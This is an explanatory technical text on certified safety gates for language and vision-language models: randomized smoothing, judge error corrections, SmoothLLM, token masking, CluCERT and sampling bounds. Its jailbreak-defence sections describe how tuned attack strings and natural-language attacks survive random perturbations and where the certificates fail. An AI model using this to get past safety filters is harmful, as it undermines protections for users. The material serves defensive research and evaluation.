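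The framework refers to two international standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 concerns hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, concerns hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. If a camera network misclassifies an overturned truck as open road, the failure falls mainly under ISO 21448, because no component has broken. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance present their confidence estimate as consistent with both standards, but they do not derive a required threshold or error rate from either, so the developer has to choose and justify these values.

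## Gating the outputs of language and vision-language models

Randomized smoothing counts votes, so it needs a small set of possible answers. A language model's replies to two nearly identical inputs rarely match word for word. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text, might answer "The road is clear" for one noisy copy of a photograph and "Nothing is blocking the road" for the next. If each distinct sentence counts as a separate class, no class wins a majority and the system has to abstain.

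### Turning text into votes

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, add a second model, the judge, which sorts the replies into classes before the votes are counted. To filter harmful content, the system keeps the text prompt fixed and adds Gaussian noise to copies of the image. The vision-language model replies to each copy, and the judge labels each reply "harmful" or "harmless". Cohen and colleagues' certificate then applies as it would to any two-class network. If the lower bound on the share of "harmless" votes is 0.93 and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.74. The certificate remains valid if the model picks its words at random, as long as each reply is drawn independently.

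For a robot, the classes can be a fixed list of actions, such as "base-forward" or "gripper-open", and the judge only has to correct typing errors. For open questions, the judge compares each reply with the earlier ones. If an earlier reply has the same meaning, the judge adds a vote to that reply's group. Otherwise, it starts a new group.

The Clopper-Pearson bound requires independent votes, but this grouping depends on the order in which replies arrive, so the votes are not strictly independent. The published algorithm also uses the same copies to find the largest group and to count it, whereas Cohen and colleagues use a separate first batch to choose the candidate. An engineer can fix both problems by choosing a reference reply from a first batch and using the judge only to check whether each new reply means the same as the reference.

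A label such as "harmless" suits a gate better than exact wording does, because a certificate for exact wording counts every rephrasing as a failure. For this reason, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with tampering in training data, certifies that an attacker cannot push the output into a predefined harmful set.

The certificate covers the majority label, not any particular reply. If 93% of the replies are harmless, a randomly chosen one still has a 7% chance of being harmful. The gate should therefore return a reply only if the judge labelled that reply harmless and "harmless" is certified as the majority label at the required radius.

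### When the judge makes mistakes

Let *p* be the true share of harmless replies, *q* the share that the judge labels harmless, and *e* the judge's error rate. The judge's "harmless" labels come from harmless replies it labels correctly and harmful replies it labels wrongly:

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Solving for *p* gives Seferis and colleagues' correction:

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With *q* = 0.93 and *e* = 0.05, *p* is 0.88/0.90, or 0.978, and the radius at σ = 0.5 rises from 0.74 to 1.00. In practice, the engineer uses the lower bound on *q* instead of its exact value.

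The corrected value is above *q* because most replies are harmless, so the judge has more chances to mislabel a harmless reply than a harmful one. Seferis and colleagues prove that *p* is at least *q* whenever *q* is above 0.5 and *e* is below 0.5. They conclude that an engineer who does not know the error rate can safely use *q* itself.

This conclusion requires the judge to mislabel harmful and harmless replies at the same rate. Suppose it misses 20% of harmful replies but never mislabels a harmless one. Then *q* = *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), so a *q* of 0.93 means *p* is only 0.9125. The bound fails even though this judge is wrong on fewer than 2% of all replies.

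With a miss rate *m* for harmful replies and a false-alarm rate *f* for harmless ones, the formula becomes

p = (q − m) / (1 − f − m)

The next table applies it to q = 0.93 and σ = 0.5.

| Judge | True harmless share | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.930 | 0.74 |
| 5% errors in both directions | 0.978 | 1.00 |
| Misses 5% of harmful replies, no false alarms | 0.926 | 0.72 |
| Misses 20% of harmful replies, no false alarms | 0.9125 | 0.68 |

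Using *q* directly is safe only if the judge's false alarms outnumber its misses among these replies. The difference is small in the table but matters more when the vote is close. With a miss rate of 20% and no false alarms, a *q* of 0.55 means only 44% of the replies are harmless, so the system would certify "harmless" when most replies are harmful.

The original correction also requires the exact error rate, but Seferis and colleagues assume only an upper limit on it. Using that limit in the formula makes the result too high. If the engineer uses 5% and the true rate is 1%, the formula gives 0.978 instead of the correct 0.939.

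It is safer to put an upper limit on the miss rate and assume no false alarms, which gives p ≥ (q − m)/(1 − m). A 5% limit at 95% confidence requires the judge to catch every reply in a sample of 59 human-labelled harmful replies. Those replies should come from the same model run on noisy images, because a judge may do worse on garbled text.

### What the image certificate takes and covers

Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with Gemma 2 9B as the judge. They used a published set of harmful requests, which the model should refuse whatever image comes with them. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the average radius from 100 noisy copies was about half that from 10,000 copies and about 60% of that from 1,000.

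They also derived a rule for predicting this loss. Compared with an unlimited number of copies, *n* copies give a radius of roughly

1 − 1.64z/√n

where *z* is 3.29 at this α. The rule gives 0.46 for 100 copies and 0.95 for 10,000, so the smaller sample should yield 49% of the larger one's radius. The Clopper-Pearson bound gives nearly the same ratio when every copy agrees, with radii of 0.75 and 1.60. The saving therefore does not come from anything special about language models. It is available whenever the votes are nearly unanimous and the gate needs only a small radius.

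Certification on four A100 GPUs took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. Batching kept the time at about 1.6 seconds for up to about 50 copies. A delay of 2.8 seconds could be acceptable for a chatbot but would usually be too long for a moving robot.

One of the four requests that Seferis and colleagues show in detail could not be certified, because most of the model's replies to it were harmful. A gate would withhold the reply in that case. A few copies are enough to show that "harmless" has no majority, so the system can stop early.

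The guarantee covers changes to the image while the text stays fixed. Adding a separate certificate for the text would not extend the same guarantee to changes in both. Suppose the vote share for "harmless" is 0.9, and each certificate guarantees a share of at least 0.6 when only its own input changes. An attacker who changes the text first can lower the share to 0.6, and changing the image as well then reduces the guaranteed share to 0.22.

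Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, calculate the worst case when the picture and the text change together. They tested their certificate on memes that combine a harmless picture and a harmless caption into something harmful. An alternative method that hides random parts of the picture and caption certified none of these examples, probably because hiding either part also hides the harm.

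Delattre and colleagues certify "unsafe" verdicts and use a threshold well below half the votes. If the filter blocks an input whenever the share of "unsafe" votes exceeds τ, the radius for a blocked input is

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

where *p* is now the share of "unsafe" votes. With p = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the radius from 0.13 to 0.77. An attacker then has to change the image much more to get a harmful input through, but the filter also blocks more harmless ones.

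### Random changes to characters

Text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise, because half a letter means nothing. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, change characters at random instead. Their defence is meant for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. It has four steps:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The changes can be insertions, single replacements or the replacement of a whole block.
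2. Run the language model on each copy.
3. Have a judge decide whether each reply is a jailbreak.
4. Take a majority vote and return a random reply that agrees with it.

Some automated attacks add a string of characters that a program has tuned to one model. Robey and colleagues found that changing 10% of the string's characters could lower an attack's success rate to below 1%.

The certificate assumes that an attack always fails if at least *k* characters of the added string change, and always succeeds otherwise. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the added string, and the defence replaces 24 at random. If *k* is 6, there is a 97.8% chance that at least six replacements fall in the added string. If the defence does this to ten copies of the prompt, most of the replies will almost certainly be safe.

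The SmoothLLM certificate assumes that an attack string stops working when enough of it is randomly changed, which Robey and colleagues call a simplifying assumption. The certificate does not cover strings that survive these changes, so it is much weaker than the Gaussian certificate, which assumes nothing about the attack beyond its size.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, showed that real attacks do not behave this way. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the success rate of one attack after *k* single-character replacements was about

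0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The rate fell quickly but levelled off at 1.3% instead of zero. It was 2.0% with ten changed characters and 9.7% with a changed block of ten.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the strict assumption with a probabilistic one, in which an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least *k* characters have changed. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, each copy in the example produces a safe reply with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. They recommend ten copies to guarantee a 95% success rate for the defence, but their formula already gives 98.6% with three copies and more than 99.99% with ten.

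These figures are too optimistic because ε is an average over many prompts, while the formula applies it to each prompt separately. Suppose 5% of attack strings survive any random change and the other 95% always fail. The average is still 5%, but the defence would fail against 5% of attacks however many copies it used. It is more reliable to run the whole defence on fresh attacks, count the failures and compute a binomial bound, as for any other gate.

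That bound would cover only the kinds of attack in the test. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence. They found that attacks in ordinary language survive character changes much better than tuned strings do. Character changes also make harmless prompts harder to read, and *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) gives the resulting loss of normal performance as the reason to use changes that preserve meaning.

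### Hiding words at random

A system can get a text certificate without assumptions about the attack by hiding random parts of the prompt. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Each copy of the prompt keeps the application's instructions and a random selection of the user's tokens. The model cannot attend to the hidden tokens, but the others keep their positions. A majority vote across the copies then decides whether to refuse or comply.

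Language models perform poorly on prompts with many missing tokens. Cheng and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on prompts with randomly hidden tokens, pairing each prompt with the correct safety label or refusal. They call this noise-augmented alignment, and it has the same purpose as training an image classifier on noisy images.

In tests on Llama 3 8B, hiding 30% of the tokens reduced the success rate of an automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, compared with 3.5% for SmoothLLM. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 96.5% to 94.1%, compared with 74.3% for SmoothLLM. Another table lists 67.9% instead of 94.1% at the same setting, although the paper describes both as results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Both tables suggest that hiding 30% of the tokens does little harm to normal use.

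The paper's certificate has a more serious problem. Suppose a prompt has *N* tokens, each copy keeps *k* of them, and an attacker changes *r*. The probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

Those copies are the same as before the attack. At worst, all the others switch from the leading answer to the runner-up, so the leading answer is safe if

pA − pB > 2(1 − ρ)

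The paper's proof reaches this condition, but its theorem and algorithm use pA − pB > 1 − 2ρ, which requires a margin smaller by 1. If copies keep 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, which could be enough to overturn a unanimous vote. The algorithm would still certify that vote against one change, because it requires a margin of only 0.4.

The next table compares the paper's radii with the largest number of changes that the proved condition can certify for a 100-token prompt when all copies agree.

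| Tokens kept | Median radius in the paper | Largest radius under the proved condition | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

A useful certificate therefore requires hiding so much of the prompt that the model can hardly answer. Even six tokens may be too few, since an added 100-character string usually contains more. The fall in attack success is still evidence that the defence works against the attacks Cheng and colleagues tried, but a gate should not rely on the published radii.

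### Replacing words with synonyms

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces words with synonyms instead of hiding them, to try to keep the text readable. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. The system then makes 1,000 copies with random synonyms, groups them by meaning and discards those outside the largest group. The classifier labels the remaining copies, and a vote over those labels decides the result. Choosing synonyms from a dictionary and from word similarities, without a language model, made the process about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method.

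With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for film review sentiment, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for mathematics problems. Without the grouping step, the radii were 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05. The paper's abstract mentions defence against jailbreaks, but the experiments cover only classification and mathematics.

The certificate uses the correct form of the condition, with an extra factor γ:

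pA − pB > 2γ(1 − ρ)

Here γ is the largest probability that the prediction changes when a copy keeps at least one word the attacker changed. Setting γ to 1 is always safe, and a smaller value gives a larger radius. Wang and colleagues set γ to the leading answer's vote share, assuming that the prediction hardly depends on which words the copy keeps. But sentiment often depends on one or two words, such as "dull" in a film review, and an attacker would choose those words.

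Two other steps undermine the guarantee. The proof assumes a replaced word has no further influence, but its synonym depends on the original word, so changing that word can also change the copies in which it is replaced. Discarding copies before the vote creates the same problem that Khilji and colleagues found in AuditVotes, because the attack can change which copies remain.

Finally, the CluCERT radius applies to the shortened text. A change to the full input could alter which words the language model keeps, and the certificate does not cover the shortening step. The radius may still be useful for ranking inputs.

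### Dropout in a text classifier

A gate can also use a separate classifier to check a language model's output. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained the text classifier DeBERTa-v3 to detect hallucinations, meaning statements that the source material does not support. The classifier reads the prompt, the source and the reply. At test time, they ran it 20 times with dropout on and averaged the probabilities.

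| 4,500 test replies | Single pass | 20 dropout passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.3% | 93.2% |
| F1 score | 0.915 | 0.931 |
| AUROC | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The F1 score combines the share of hallucinations that the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With dropout, the classifier produced about 86 more correct labels, whereas ten of the 19 language models in Caiado and Hahsler's study became less accurate. But the classifier's AUROC hardly changed, so dropout barely improved the ranking of replies. A gate's designer can choose the threshold, and a better threshold on the single-pass score might achieve much of the same gain.

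Differences between training runs may also matter more than dropout. In another experiment in the same paper, Chundru and Biswas trained the classifier on the full training set again and reported an F1 score of 0.95, a larger improvement over 0.915 than dropout produced.

They also calculated the spread of the 20 outputs but did not test a gate that rejects replies with a high spread. They used the spread only as one of four inputs to a second classifier, which had a lower AUROC of 0.960. The experiment therefore supports averaging dropout passes but provides no evidence that the spread is a useful uncertainty score.

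The test may also be easier than real use, because ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated replies on request. When Chundru and Biswas removed the source material from the question-answering examples, the F1 score fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, so the classifier could evidently recognize most false answers without checking them against the source.

On biomedical claims, the classifier's AUROC was 0.515, barely better than guessing, and it labelled nearly all claims as hallucinations. The dropout spread should have been high on these unfamiliar inputs, but the paper does not report it. A classifier pretrained on biomedical texts reached an AUROC of 0.808 after training on 484 examples, so suitable training data helped far more than dropout did on the original test.

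### Why builders sample several answers instead

Chundru and Biswas could switch on dropout because they had the classifier's weights. Many applications, however, use a large model through an online service that returns only its output. Robey and colleagues point out that a defence for such a model has to work through queries alone. It can change the prompt or query the model again.

A language model usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so repeated calls with the same prompt often give different replies. Builders can use this variation without changing the network, whether or not they have the weights. Developers often train large models without dropout, in which case the Bayesian argument for Monte Carlo dropout does not apply to the spread in outputs from dropout masks added later.

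Dropout would also need a judge, because if two masks produce different first words, the rest of the replies can differ too, and the engineer has to compare whole texts. Sampling takes less compute than dropout because several replies can share the computation for the prompt, while each dropout mask requires processing it again.

Sampling shows how much one fixed network's replies vary, while Monte Carlo dropout tries to show how much the answer depends on uncertain weights. With either method, all the outputs can repeat a mistake that the model has learned.

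*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) estimates how often a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt by sampling repeated replies, labeling each one, and computing a Clopper-Pearson interval. In one test with a budget of 1,000 tokens, no replies were harmful, but the upper bound on the harmful-reply rate was still 26%, a bound that corresponds to only about 12 complete replies. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1% takes 299 replies, all harmless, which is too many for most live gates. The result also applies only to that exact prompt, because the method doesn't test variations of it.

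Nazeri and colleagues also search directly for harmful replies and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The sum is a lower bound on the chance of harm and has no sampling error. With this method, they found small risks that ordinary sampling missed. A gate could use the bound to reject a prompt, but not to accept one, because the search may have missed other harmful replies.
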